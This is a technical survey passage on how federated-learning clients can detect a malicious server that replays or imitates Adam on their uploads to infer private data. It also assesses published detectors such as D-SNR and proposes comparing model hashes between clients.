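| History fit | received and uploaded values of some weights, for every round | a small search |
| Loss floor | one number per round | one evaluation on the client's records |
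| Outside data | one number per round and a set of other records | one evaluation on those records |

### Exact match with an earlier upload

A client can check whether the model it receives exactly matches one it has uploaded. This check detects replay in every attacked round. It detects Adam imitation, as Diana and colleagues describe it, only in the first attacked round, and misses it entirely if the server computes its first step from the last honest round. With thousands of weights, an honest average of different models will not match an uploaded model by chance.

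To check whether the server has sent back one of its earlier uploads, a client can store a cryptographic hash of each upload instead of the model itself. The hash is a 32-byte fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the model changes. The client compares the hash of every arriving model with the whole list, so it can also detect a server that pauses between attacks and later sends back an older upload. Even a phone that takes part twice in a year can use this check, because ordinary averaging is very unlikely to return a model unchanged hundreds of rounds after the phone uploaded it.

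The client has to hash the weights in the format used to transmit them, because rounding them to fewer digits changes the hash. It also has to leave out weights that nobody trains, such as the frozen main model in fine-tuning with adapters, because these match in every honest round.

A server can defeat the hash by adding a trace of noise. A client that keeps a full copy of its last upload, which Carletti and colleagues consider a "minimal memory overhead", can measure closeness instead:

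$$\rho = \frac{\|\theta^{t+1} - \theta_c^t\|}{\|\theta^t - \theta_c^t\|}$$

The ratio $\rho$ is the distance from the client's upload to the next model it receives, divided by the distance the client's own training moved the model. It is zero in a replay, where the server sends the client's upload back to it. In the earlier example, hospital A received 1.0, returned 0.6 and then received the honest average of 0.75, so $\rho$ is 0.15/0.4, or 0.375. If the other clients return the shared model unchanged and this client has a share $p$ in the average, $\rho$ is $1-p$. That is 0.9 for one of ten equal clients, but only 0.1 for a client that holds nine tenths of the records.

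If the server has announced that it adds noise, for instance for differential privacy, the client can calculate how far a replayed model would lie from its own upload. For noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each of $d$ weights, the distance is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.047 for 2,177 weights and $\sigma = 0.001$. A received model at almost exactly that distance is suspicious if the client's own training moved the weights much further. Noise that the client adds before uploading doesn't affect this check, because the client compares the received model with what it actually uploaded.

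The most likely innocent cause of an exact match is a round with a single participant. If every other client drops out, an honest server's average is the remaining client's own model. The server is not attacking in this case, but it holds the same information that one round of replay would have given it. Personalised training, in which each client gets a model adapted to its own data, can also produce matches. In some designs, the last layers are private to each client. If the server stores and returns those layers, they would match the client's copy while the other layers differ.

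### Steps of equal size

To look for Adam's first step, the client subtracts the model it received last time from the one it has just received. Nearly all the differences should have size $\alpha$. With the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, even a weight whose pseudo-gradient is $10^{-6}$ moves by 99% of $\alpha$. Only weights that the client's training hardly changed, such as those of inactive neurons, stay where they were.

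A client can divide the standard deviation of these sizes by their mean, leaving out the weights that did not move. The result is close to zero after a first Adam step. It would be about 0.76 if an honest server's changes followed a normal distribution.

Leaving out Adam's bias correction would not hide the pattern, because every weight would move by the same amount, $\alpha(1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$, which is about 3.2 times $\alpha$ at the usual settings. Kingma and Ba give the same expression as the upper limit on a step in ordinary Adam. A weight's step approaches that limit only if its gradient was zero in every earlier step.

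Steps of equal size across weights are weak evidence of an attack on their own. An honest server that runs FedAdam can produce them in its first round or after a restart, and one that uses only the signs of the averaged pseudo-gradients produces them in every round. The directions of the steps are more informative, because in Adam imitation every weight moves in the same direction as in the client's own latest training, while in an honest federation the other clients' updates push many weights the opposite way.

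To see how many, suppose there are $N$ equal clients whose pseudo-gradients are normally distributed, with correlation $r$ between any two clients. The correlation between one client's pseudo-gradient and the average is then

$$q = \sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)r}{N}}$$

and the two have the same sign on a share $\frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin q$ of the weights. Ten unrelated clients give 60%. If the clients have similar data and $r$ is 0.9, the share is 90%, so a client should take notice only of agreement that is practically complete.

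The pattern is also short-lived, because only the first step is equal. If the attack pauses after its first message, the client has to compare each new model with all its saved ones instead of only the last. For a client with 100 saved models, that is 100 comparisons per new model, which takes little compute if the network is small. A phone that has saved no models cannot make the comparison.

A more careful server could avoid equal steps by updating Adam's moving averages with the client's pseudo-gradients from earlier honest rounds. If it instead gave each layer its own $\alpha$, the steps would still be equal within a layer, and the client would find the pattern by checking each layer separately.

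### Fitting Adam to the client's own history

The client can also check later steps by computing the updates Adam would make from its own saved pseudo-gradients. It only has to find $\alpha$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, since $\epsilon$ has little effect.

The second step shows why so few unknowns are a problem for the attacker. Let $r_i$ be the pseudo-gradient of weight $i$ in the second attacked round divided by its pseudo-gradient in the first. Working through Adam's formulas, with $\epsilon$ ignored, the second step relative to the first is

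$$\frac{(\beta_1 + r_i)/(1+\beta_1)}{\sqrt{(\beta_2 + r_i^2)/(1+\beta_2)}}$$

At the usual settings, a weight whose pseudo-gradient stayed the same moves by the full $\alpha$ again. If the pseudo-gradient halved, the weight moves by 0.93 $\alpha$, and if it vanished, by 0.67 $\alpha$. If it kept its size but changed sign, the weight moves back by 0.05 $\alpha$. The client can read $\alpha$ from the first step, and can normally solve for $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ using two weights whose pseudo-gradients changed by different ratios. It can then check these values against the thousands of other weights. If the server is honest, there is no reason for the values to fit them all.

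With more rounds, the client can search systematically over Adam's parameters $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. For each candidate pair, it runs Adam's moving averages over its saved pseudo-gradients to get a predicted direction $u$. Least squares then gives the best step size, $\alpha = -\langle d,u\rangle/\langle u,u\rangle$, where $d$ is the actual change in the received model, so the client doesn't have to search over step sizes. Trying 40 values of each parameter takes 1,600 combinations. To catch a server that prepared its averages during honest rounds, the client repeats the search for each possible starting round.

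The same method also works for variants of replay. A server might use plain gradient descent with a learning rate other than 1, sending $\theta^t - s\Delta_c^t$ for some $s$. The client then receives a model exactly on the line through the last model it received and its upload. When $s$ is larger than 1, the server has moved the model further in the client's direction than the client did, which an average cannot do unless other clients' updates happened to point the same way.

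A value of $s$ below 1 is weaker evidence, because an honest server can also produce one. This happens in the two-weight example from the comparison of replay and Adam imitation if we add a second client with the same curvatures and equal weight in the average. The first client's optimum is $(1,1)$, and the second's is the starting point $(0,0)$. In the first honest round, the second client doesn't change the weights, so the average lies halfway along the line and $s$ is 0.5.

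A client can run this check with little storage. A network with 15 inputs and one hidden layer of 128 neurons has 2,177 weights and biases, so saving the received and uploaded models for 100 rounds takes less than 2 megabytes. Saving both models for ResNet18 would take about 88 megabytes per round. But Adam treats each weight separately, so the client can run the check on a sample of the weights. It could save 10,000 randomly chosen weights, at 80 kilobytes per round, and keep the choice secret from the server.

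If the server pauses its attack in some rounds, the search is harder but still possible. A client that does not know which 5 of its last 20 rounds the server attacked faces 15,504 possible combinations, but it can avoid trying them all by building up the sequence one message at a time. Once it has found two attacked messages and estimated the settings, it can predict the next one and wait for it, however many honest rounds come in between. A client that seldom takes part gives the server few Adam steps, but this also leaves the client few steps to fit.

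Adding random noise is a better way for the server to evade detection. If the server adds independent noise with standard deviation $k\alpha$ to each weight in every message, and Adam's steps are close to full size, the fit explains only about $1/(1+2k^2)$ of the variation in the changes the client sees. That is a third when the noise is as large as the step. When an honest server takes a plain average of ten unrelated clients, one client's pseudo-gradient explains $q^2$, or about 10%, of the change in the shared model. The attacker would need noise about twice as large as the step to bring the fit down to that level. The noise hinders the attack relatively little, because the attacker knows what he added and can keep it out of the model he is building.

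Honest training can also look like an attack when clients are similar. With a correlation of 0.9 among the ten clients, one client's pseudo-gradient explains 91% of an honest change. The client should therefore judge a fit by how much it leaves unexplained. A fit that is exact up to rounding error is very hard to explain by honest training unless the client was the only participant in those rounds. A fit of 90% could come from an attack with noise or from honest training among similar hospitals.

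Servers already use a related test on clients. *FedRecover* (2022) describes a defence by Zhang and co-workers in which the server predicts a client's update from its earlier ones and flags the client if the two disagree in several rounds. Their method approximates the curvature of the loss with one matrix for all clients, which *FedRecover* found too inaccurate for its own task of rebuilding a poisoned model. A client testing a server has to look for models that match its predictions too closely. A mismatch alone is not evidence of an attack, because honest models also depend on other clients' uploads, which it never sees. The client's task is easier in one respect, because Adam's rule is exact and requires no approximation.

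### A loss below the honest level

Averaging normally keeps the shared model away from any one client's optimum, so the loss that a client measures on the models it receives stays above a certain level. If the server isolates the client, the loss can fall below that level. To detect this, the client can compute the loss of each received model before training, using the same records every time. It needs to store only the resulting loss values.

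The two-client example shows what it would see. The first client's loss is $\frac12[(1-x)^2 + 0.01(1-y)^2]$, where $x$ is the steep weight and $y$ the flat one. As before, each client takes one step per round with a learning rate of 0.5, and the attacker uses $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. To keep the comparison simple, all three servers start from $(0,0)$.

| Updates by the server | Honest average | Replay | Adam imitation |
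|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.036 | 0.324 |
| 3 | 0.163 | 0.013 | 0.249 |
| 4 | 0.146 | 0.007 | 0.184 |
| 5 | 0.138 | 0.005 | 0.130 |
| 6 | 0.134 | 0.005 | 0.087 |

With an honest server, the loss levels off near 0.126, its value at the midpoint between the two clients' optima. With replay, the loss is below that level after two updates. With Adam imitation, this takes six updates, and for the first four the loss is higher than with an honest server. A client that looked only for an unusually fast fall would therefore suspect the honest server instead of the malicious one.

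The client in this example could not have known that the floor was 0.126, because the floor depends on the other client's data. If the attack starts in the first round, the client has no losses from honest rounds to compare with. It can train privately to find the lowest loss its records allow, which is zero here, but it still has to guess how close to that minimum an honest average would come.

An attack that starts late is much easier to see. Diana and colleagues begin theirs after 100 honest rounds. Suppose honest training in the example has settled at $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the client next uploads $(0.75, 0.5025)$. In both replay and the printed version of Adam imitation, the server first sends this upload back. The measured loss drops from 0.126 to 0.032 in one round, and the next Adam message lowers it to 0.012.

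Pausing the attack would make it easier to detect. If the server alternates between attacked and honest rounds, the loss falls, jumps back to about 0.126 and falls again, so the honest rounds give the client the baseline it lacked. A client that rarely takes part can't make this comparison, because it only sees the loss fall between two distant rounds, which hundreds of rounds of honest training could easily have caused.

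The client can also check the size of its own update. At the honest solution, the two clients' updates are equal and opposite, and each client still moves the steep weight by 0.25 every round. Under replay, the client's movement halves each round and soon almost disappears. However, a decaying learning rate also shrinks updates, so the client has to allow for any schedule it has been given.

The check is weakest for what an attribute-inference attacker may want most. In the example, the flat weight never contributes more than 0.005 to the loss. A server could send the honest value of the steep weight and imitate Adam only on the flat one, and the loss would look almost normal throughout. Diana and colleagues do not propose this attack, but the server would need no further information to carry it out. A history fit on separate groups of weights could detect the attack, which a fit to the whole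 model might miss.

Adding noise hides the attack less well from this check than from the history fit. On average, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every weight raises the loss by $\sigma^2/2$ times the sum of the curvatures. In the example, noise about twice the size of the Adam step would add 0.022 to the loss, and the sixth update would have a loss of 0.109, still below the honest floor. A model with many steep directions would lose much more accuracy. That could push the loss back above the floor, but it would also disturb the pseudo-gradients the attacker relies on.

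If all clients have similar data, the honest floor is close to each client's own minimum and the check has little to detect. The attacker also has less to gain, as the small benefit of Adam imitation on the medical records showed.

Lyu and Chen provide some evidence that a single other participant can make a measurable difference. For one field of their shopping records, gradient matching was right 99% of the time on an isolated client, 89% with one other participant and 86% with ten participants in total. For the other five fields, going from two participants to ten lowered accuracy by at most three points. This evidence is only indirect, because they measured the attack's success and not the client's loss.

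Honest training can also push the loss below its earlier level, for example when clients with similar data join or the operator lowers the learning rate after a long plateau. Personalised training lowers the loss on purpose, and a client cannot tell personalised training from isolation by looking at the loss alone. The loss test by Carletti and colleagues would not raise an alarm in any of these cases, because it detects rises in the loss.

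### Records unlike the client's own

A low loss on the client's own records is less worrying if the model also keeps improving on other people's records. If the server isolates the client, that improvement should stop, because the model no longer includes new updates from other clients. A hospital could check this by testing each model it receives on a public dataset, or on records from a region with a different population.

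In the two-client example, suppose the first client has a few records that resemble the second client's, so it can estimate the loss $\frac12(x^2 + 0.01y^2)$. After six updates, the losses are as follows.

| Server | Loss on own records | Loss on outside records |
|---|---|---|
| Honest average | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Replay | 0.005 | 0.485 |
| Adam imitation | 0.087 | 0.173 |

The outside loss rises even under the honest server, since training started at the second client's optimum. The gap between the two columns distinguishes the attacks from honest training. In a real federation, the client should first record how large the gap normally is, because outside records may be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the server, such as another hospital coding smoking differently.

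A client with no outside records can hold out some of its own records from training. The optimal local model is likely to overfit, so a model approaching it should improve on the training records and stall or get worse on the held-out ones. This doesn't depend on clients having different kinds of data. Nasr and colleagues drew every participant's data at random from the same collection, and isolation still made their membership inference more accurate on all four classifiers in that experiment.

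They also found that, as training went on, gradients shrank for records in the training set but not for other records. A client could therefore compare gradient sizes as well as losses on the two sets. The client has to look for a gap that widens after being stable, because a wide gap can occur without an attack. One pretrained image classifier they downloaded from a public repository was right on 99% of its training images but 44% of its test images.

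A client with few validation records may take longer to notice an attack. In the medical experiment, each client set aside 10% of its records for validation, or about 67 people. In a sample that small, a few unusually large bills can shift the average error. The client can reduce this noise by comparing successive models' errors on each person.

Some servers could pass the test while isolating the client. In the attack by Wang and colleagues, the server's extra training on other images might keep the model's performance on outside data from falling. They claim that isolating the client does not harm the federation, so the other participants might have no reason to complain. A server that attacks for only a few rounds may stop before the gap appears. Personalised training can legitimately widen the gap, just as it lowers the loss on the client's own records, and the client can only ask whether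 it agreed to personalisation.

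## Published detectors and what they would miss

Researchers have tested several detectors against real attacks, but not against replay or Adam imitation. The detectors mainly target attacks that alter the model to make it leak data. These attacks usually damage the model. For example, its accuracy may collapse, its neurons may become copies of one another, or one record's gradient may be far larger than the rest. Replay does no such damage, because the client receives a model that it trained itself.

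### A record that dominates the gradient

Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, the paper that introduced SEER, also proposed a detector called the disaggregation signal-to-noise ratio, or D-SNR. The client computes each record's gradient separately. In every linear or convolutional layer, it divides the size of the largest gradient by the combined size of the others, and it keeps the highest ratio:

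$$\text{D-SNR} = \max_{W}\ \frac{\max_i \|g_{i,W}\|}{\sum_i \|g_{i,W}\| - \max_i \|g_{i,W}\|}$$

Here $g_{i,W}$ is the gradient of record $i$ at layer $W$. If 64 records have equally large gradients, the ratio is 1/63, or about 0.016. If one gradient is 100 times as large as each of the others, the ratio is about 1.6. The attack by Wen and colleagues, which sets most of the last layer's weights to zero, makes the ratio infinite.

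Garov and colleagues weakened that attack to see whether it could avoid detection. They combined D-SNR with a check for convolutional filters that copy their input. For each filter in the first layer, the check divides the largest absolute value by the sum of the other absolute values. This ratio is infinite for a filter that only copies, but it stayed below 0.3 in eight snapshots of honest training and four SEER models. They then attacked 100 batches of 128 images.

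| Attack | Batches with a good reconstruction | Good reconstructions without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, strongest setting | 77 | 4 |
| Wen and colleagues, second strongest | 63 | 8 |
| Wen and colleagues, third strongest | 52 | 4 |
| Wen and colleagues, weakest | 8 | 1 |
| LOKI | 100 | 0 |
| SEER | 90 | 90 |

Weakening Wen and colleagues' attack made it fail more often but hardly helped it avoid detection. SEER set off no alarms because it separates the records only after the server has applied its secret decoder.

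D-SNR also misses attacks that expose many records at once. Wang and Li ran the inserted-layer attack by Fowl and colleagues with 128 bins, and D-SNR stayed close to zero, below the threshold of 1 above which they treat a value as malicious. When the layer separates all the records, no single record dominates the gradient. Wang and Li add that D-SNR may instead have stayed low because it left out the inserted layer.

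An honest server's model can also trigger an alarm if it has overfitted, because most records then have tiny gradients and a single badly predicted record can dominate the batch's gradient. Garov and colleagues still consider this alarm useful, because the record really is exposed. A client that only wants to protect its data can skip the round whether or not the server cheated, but an auditor cannot treat a high D-SNR as proof of cheating.

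### The client's last upload as a baseline

Carletti and colleagues use three checks. One inspects the weights and biases of each linear layer and needs no earlier model. At the standard settings, any of these conditions raises an alarm:

- The average distance between two neurons' weight vectors is below 0.001.
- The rank of the weight matrix is below 80% of the highest possible rank.
- The entropy of the weights, after sorting them into bins by value, is below 3 bits.
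- The biases are in ascending order or evenly spaced.

These conditions fit binning, which gives every neuron the same weights and turns the biases into a series of thresholds. But the published rules imply that a server could evade them. In a layer with 15 inputs, random noise of 0.0002 on each weight raises the average distance above 0.001 and gives the matrix full rank. Shuffling the neurons puts the biases out of order. Even without noise, 15 different weights can have an entropy of up to 3.9 bits. Binning would still work, except for records very close to a threshold. A client could counter the noise by dividing the distance between neurons by their typical length, since the ratio would still be tiny.

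As written, the rules also flag every layer with one output, such as the last layer of a model that predicts medical bills, because a single bias is always sorted. A client with such a model has to exempt that layer.

The other two checks compare the incoming model with the one the client trained in the last round it joined. The client runs both models on its own records and computes each record's loss and gradient. It raises an alarm if at least two of the four loss conditions or at least two of the three gradient conditions hold.

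| Quantity | Standard condition | Conservative condition |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss | above 10, and over 10 times the old largest loss | above 25, and over 20 times the old largest loss |
| Share of records with a loss more than 3 standard deviations above the old mean | over 10% | over 50% |
| 95th percentile of the losses | over 3 times the old value | over 3 times the old value |
| Standard deviation of the losses divided by their mean | over 1.5 times the old value | over 2 times the old value |
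| Mean gradient size | falls by over 50% | falls by over 80% |
| Standard deviation of gradient sizes | falls by over 20% | falls by over 40% |
| Mean gradient size, test for collapse | below 10% of the old value | below 10% of the old value |

The loss check suits Geminio, which raises the loss on the images it targets. The gradient check is aimed at SEER, whose models produce unusually small gradients.

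Carletti and colleagues tested Geminio, SEER, Scale-MIA and an attack that pairs neurons with opposite weights, so that at most one neuron in each pair is active. They ran 22 combinations of attack, dataset, model and federation size, ten times each. The true positive rate (the share of attacks flagged) was 1.0 in every combination. This does not rule out occasional misses. A ten-client combination contained about 80 attacks, from two victims, four attacked rounds and ten runs. Even if these attacks were independent, a detector that misses 1% of attacks would have about a 45% chance of catching them all.

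The false positive rate ranged from 0 to 0.339 and was below 0.01 in 19 of the 22 combinations. The three exceptions all had ten clients. The two highest rates, 0.339 and 0.243, came from the Scale-MIA tests. They fell to 0.041 and 0.037 with the conservative thresholds, while the true positive rate stayed close to 1. With the data divided evenly among clients, one combination still had a false positive rate of 0.228.

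The loss check caused most of the false alarms in the two worst combinations. The baseline may explain this, because a client's own upload fits its records unusually well, so an honest average tends to have a higher loss, especially if the clients' data differ. The training method may also matter, because Carletti and colleagues took the training algorithm for each test from the paper that proposed the attack. With ten clients, CIFAR-10 images and the same network, the false positive rate was 0.339 in the Scale-MIA tests but 0.073 in the SEER tests.

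They also tested SEER and Geminio with only 30% of clients participating in each round, so the baseline was often several rounds old. They measured detection by the area under the curve of true against false positive rates, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. It was about 0.99 with ten clients and 0.999 with a hundred.

Those clients still took part far more often than phones do. At 30% participation, the average gap between a client's rounds is little more than three rounds, whereas Google's keyboard training had gaps of hundreds. Carletti and colleagues let a new client use a randomly initialised model as its baseline, but in their tests only about 3% of clients would still have been new after ten rounds. A phone might first join after a thousand rounds and compare a well-trained honest model with a random one. The honest model could have much smaller gradients, which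 the gradient check treats as suspicious.

The checks also take time. On a data-centre GPU, with 64 images and a ResNet18 model, the weight check took 0.16 seconds, the loss check 1.4 seconds and the gradient check 10.5 seconds. A hospital could probably run all three every round, but the gradient check might be too slow for a phone.

### Five trial steps

Wang and Li's detector needs no earlier model. Before normal training, the client takes five gradient steps on 128 of its own records and saves the state of the model after each one. It tracks the mean, standard deviation and largest absolute value of the weights and biases in selected layers, and of the activations after batch normalisation. For each quantity $x$, it computes a Z-score

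$$Z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that quantity's earlier values in the trial. An alarm follows if any Z-score exceeds a threshold.

Because the history is so short, $\sigma$ can be tiny and an ordinary change can produce a large score. If a layer's mean weight is 1.000 and then 1.001, $\sigma$ is 0.0005. A next value of 1.010 then scores 19, although the mean has changed by less than 1%. In Wang and Li's own results, the highest score for one honest model was 9.44, while the scores of an honest ResNet18 rose to nearly 4,000 over a longer training run.

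The paper reports detection results only for the attack by Wen and colleagues, which D-SNR already detects. After one trial step, the biases of the last layer scored about 98 billion, far above any honest model. But one of the scores for the same layer's weights was only about 2,160, below the peak for honest models. The paper gives no numerical threshold, true positive rate or false positive rate, and it does not test the detector on SEER. Carletti and colleagues also object that the detector checks a fixed list of layers, so an attack elsewhere in the model could go undetected.

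### Accuracy and single neurons

Gomes and colleagues designed three detectors for attacks that train a neuron to reveal a hidden field. All three compare the incoming model with the last model the client received, not with the client's last upload.

Their simplest detector measures accuracy on the client's training records and raises an alarm if it drops by more than three standard deviations. If the standard deviation comes from the usual binomial formula, then at 77% accuracy the threshold is a drop of 4.8 percentage points for a client with 700 records and 1.3 points for a client with 10,000. The smaller threshold may explain why clients with more records had slightly more false alarms.

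Another detector uses the ROC AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive record above a random negative one. The detector responds to any rise or fall in the AUC larger than a set threshold.

The third detector makes a histogram of the weights entering each neuron in the second linear layer and compares it with the histogram from the previous model. It measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

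$$\text{KL}(P, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

where $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the shares of the neuron's weights in bin $i$ before and after the change. The detector computes this in both directions and uses the smaller value. If it exceeds a threshold, the client restores the neuron's old weights and carries on training. With the other two detectors, a client that suspects an attack has to leave.

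Gomes and colleagues tested the detectors against the sign-reading attack and the simpler version with one neuron for each possible value of the field. They used the same portraits and app-permission decisions as in their attacks and repeated each experiment 32 times.

| Detector | Attacks detected, portraits | Attacks detected, permissions | False positives, permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about 87% to 100% | about 80% to 85% | about 8% of users |
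| ROC AUC | 100% | about 90% | about 3% of users |
| Weight histograms | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 0% of neurons |

The last column mixes two units. The permissions model had 128 neurons in the layer that the histogram detector monitors. If the detector wrongly flagged one neuron in a thousand, independently, about 12% of honest rounds would have at least one false alarm. The client would lose only one neuron's latest weights per alarm, so a higher false-alarm rate is acceptable for the histogram detector than for the others.

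For the ROC AUC and histogram detectors, the researchers used the threshold that best separated attacks from honest rounds in their experiments, which a real client would not know. They also tested a fixed histogram threshold of 0.1556, chosen to limit false alarms early in training. It detected about as many attacks on the permissions model as the best threshold did, but missed more of the individual neurons in the simpler attack. This is encouraging, although they chose and tested the fixed threshold on the same dataset.

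The accuracy and ROC AUC detectors worked better for some users than for others. Attacks were easier to miss when the model already performed badly on a user's records, because its accuracy had less room to fall. Most of the false alarms came from a few users whose scores fluctuated early in training. These users had unusual data, so warnings may be least reliable for the people whose records stand out most.

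### Can a strong attack be stealthy?

Garov and colleagues present SEER as an effective attack and see "no clear ways to detect it currently". Wang and Li argue that attacks of this kind cannot be both very effective and stealthy, and therefore "do not constitute a serious threat" to practical systems.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection. Garov and colleagues showed that SEER passes D-SNR and the check for copying filters. They dismissed monitoring the loss as a third check because a single client's loss is noisy and SEER needs only one round, which can be the first. Carletti and colleagues later found that SEER makes the model's accuracy on the client's records collapse, and their combined checks detected the attack every time. For SEER as published, Carletti and colleagues' experiments support Wang and Li's conclusion better than Wang and Li's own experiments do.

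The collapse is expected because SEER's objective contains no term for classifying images correctly. An attacker could add one, along with a penalty for unusually small gradients. Carletti and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks will have to keep the model's behaviour consistent with honest training. Nobody seems to have tested how many images SEER could still steal under that constraint, and any general claim that strong attacks cannot be stealthy depends on the answer.

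Wang and Li also argue that the client's own training undoes the manipulation. Garov and colleagues' figures partly support this. With eight clients and a small learning rate, SEER's success rate fell from 94.2% to 89.2% after three rounds of ordinary training and to 6.1% after five. But the rate was still 91.4% after one round with a learning rate five times as large, so the number of steps seems to matter more than the learning rate.

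Wang and Li assume in both arguments that the attacker and the client have different goals for the model. SEER's server needs gradients it can decode, while the client needs correct predictions. A server that uses replay or Adam imitation seeks the model that best fits the client's records, which is also the goal of the client's training. Wang and Li write about reconstruction, so these attacks do not refute their claim, but their reasons for expecting a strong attack to be detectable do not apply to replay or Adam imitation.

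### The detectors under replay

The following table and the rest of this section are inferences from the published rules, not measurements.

| Detector | Replay | Adam imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Garov and colleagues, D-SNR | silent unless the model overfits strongly | silent unless the model overfits strongly |
| Carletti and colleagues, weights | silent | silent unless the steps are far larger than the weights |
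| Carletti and colleagues, loss and gradients | silent | depends on step size and pauses |
| Wang and Li, Z-scores | probably silent | unknown for large steps |
| Gomes and colleagues, accuracy | silent | silent unless a step damages the model |
| Gomes and colleagues, ROC AUC | possible alarm when the attack starts | possible alarm when the attack starts or a step is large |
| Gomes and colleagues, weight histograms | possible alarm when the attack starts | possible alarm whenever a step is large |

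In a replayed round, the incoming model is the client's last upload, which is also the baseline that Carletti and colleagues use. The client is comparing a model with itself, so the losses and gradients are identical, every ratio is 1, and every fall is 0%. The one remaining condition counts records whose loss is more than three standard deviations above the mean. The standard threshold requires more than 10% of records to be that far above it, but by Cantelli's inequality, at most 10% of any set of numbers can be. The loss and gradient checks would therefore not detect any replayed round.

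Carletti and colleagues also define an "aggressive" setting, which could raise an alarm under replay. It treats the 95th percentile of the losses as suspicious if it is more than 0.8 times the old value, so two identical models meet this condition. A client with more than 1% of its losses far above the mean would also meet a second condition. Such an alarm would be weak evidence of an attack, because most honest models with a slightly higher loss would trigger it too.

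With standard thresholds, honest training can look more suspicious than replay. In the two-client example where honest training has settled, the client's upload has a loss of 0.032 on its own records. The next honest average has a loss of 0.126, 3.9 times as high, while under replay the loss does not change. If every record's loss rises by that factor, honest training meets one of the two conditions needed for an alarm.

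A client running these checks already stores its last upload, so to fix this it only has to test whether each new model it receives is the same or nearly the same as that upload. It could also keep the previous model it received, which would let it notice an unusual fall in the loss.

The other detectors also have little to detect. Wang and Li's trial steps would continue the client's own training. Those steps shrink as the client nears its optimum, but a Z-score divides by the variation in earlier steps, so it stays the same if all the steps shrink by the same factor.

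D-SNR could rise late in the attack. Suppose the model fits 31 of 32 records so well that each has a gradient of size 0.01, while the other still has a gradient of size 1. D-SNR is then 1/0.31, or 3.2, compared with 0.03 when all the gradients are equal. But the client would get the same value if it tested its own last upload, so it could not conclude from the alarm that the server was the cause.

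Gomes and colleagues' detectors are more likely to detect replay because they use the last received model as the baseline. Accuracy on the client's records would normally rise under replay, so the accuracy detector would miss it. The ROC AUC detector, which works only for classifiers, could respond to a sudden rise when replay starts after many honest rounds. The histogram detector might also detect the start because, once the shared model has settled, one client's training can change the weights more than a round of averaging does. Both alarms would probably stop after the first replayed rounds, as the changes become smaller.

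### Adam imitation and the experiments it needs

Adam imitation is harder to judge because the server's step can make the model better or worse than the client's last upload. In the same two-client example, suppose the server first returns the client's own upload, as Diana and colleagues describe, and then takes one Adam step. The step size, $\alpha$, determines whether the new model's loss is higher or lower than that of the client's latest upload.

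| $\alpha$ | Loss relative to the latest upload |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 3.5 times |
| 1 | 31 times |

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss would rise less than in an honest round, but with $\alpha = 1$ the step overshoots the optimum so far that the loss check would probably raise an alarm. An attacker has reason to avoid such large steps because they slow him down, but he has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing how far each weight should move, so some clients might still see a spike in loss.

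A very large $\alpha$ could even trigger the weight check. Adam's first step moves almost every weight up or down by $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is far larger than the weights, almost all of them end up near one of two values, and their entropy falls to about 1 bit or less. Diana and colleagues searched values of $\alpha$ up to 50 but do not report how large the chosen steps were relative to the weights. The histogram detector should respond to smaller steps, since it needs only a clear change in one neuron's weights. It might work poorly on their network, though, because each hidden neuron has only as many incoming weights as the data have input columns, which is too few for a reliable histogram.

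The amount of local training also affects detection. If both clients in the example take ten steps per round instead of one, their uploads fit their own records much better. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the Adam model's loss is then about 5.5 times the latest upload's loss, while the honest average's loss is about 110 times the latest upload's. A client that raises its thresholds until honest rounds stop causing alarms would also miss the attack.

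Pauses could make the attack visible to the gradient check. Suppose the server sends honest models for a while, then a stored Adam model that is much closer to the client's optimum than the client's last upload. If the distance along the steep weight drops from 0.25 to 0.1, each record's gradient shrinks by about 60%. That would raise an alarm at the standard thresholds but not at the conservative ones. This example assumes that the model can fit every record perfectly. With real records, individual gradients do not vanish at the optimum, so they could shrink much less. Diana and colleagues expect gaps between attacked rounds to make detection harder, and only an experiment can show whether that holds for this check.

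Such an experiment should vary the step size, the number of local steps and the length of the pauses, using neural networks and real records. It should also run the detectors on honest training with the same clients, and set their thresholds so that they all have the same false positive rate. Otherwise, a detector could appear to catch Adam imitation only because it flags most models trained by clients whose data differ.

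## Comparing models between clients and verifying the server

In both replay and Adam imitation, the server sends one client a model that the other clients do not get. Two clients can therefore expose either attack by comparing the models they received, without analysing the weights or the loss. Cryptography and trusted hardware can also keep the server from obtaining the individual upload that both attacks need.

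### Comparing hashes

Each client hashes the model it receives, together with the round number, and sends the hash to the other clients. If the protocol requires the server to send everyone the same model, the hashes must match. If the server attacks one hospital in a federation of ten by sending it a different model, that hospital's hash will differ from the other nine, regardless of how similar the hospitals' records are.

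Clients should compare the models they receive before they upload. Comparing stored lists once a month would still reveal the attack, but only after the server had received the uploads. Clients should exchange hashes rather than the models themselves, because in a replayed round the model that client A receives is its own private upload, and sending it to the other clients would expose it to them too.

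The comparison needs a channel that the server can't tamper with. Clients usually communicate only through the server, which could replace A's hash with the one B expects. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, propose that clients sign their messages. The server can then relay the hashes but not forge them, provided each client gets the others' public keys from an authority it trusts. Hospitals could compare hashes on a shared web page or by telephone. In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), intermediate servers pass on authentication codes for the model, and a user who receives conflicting codes stops taking part.

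The peers must also be honest. If a share $f$ of the other participants works for the server and A asks $k$ of them at random, the chance that all $k$ lie is about $f^k$. With five peers, the chance is 3% if half the participants are dishonest and 59% if nine in ten are.

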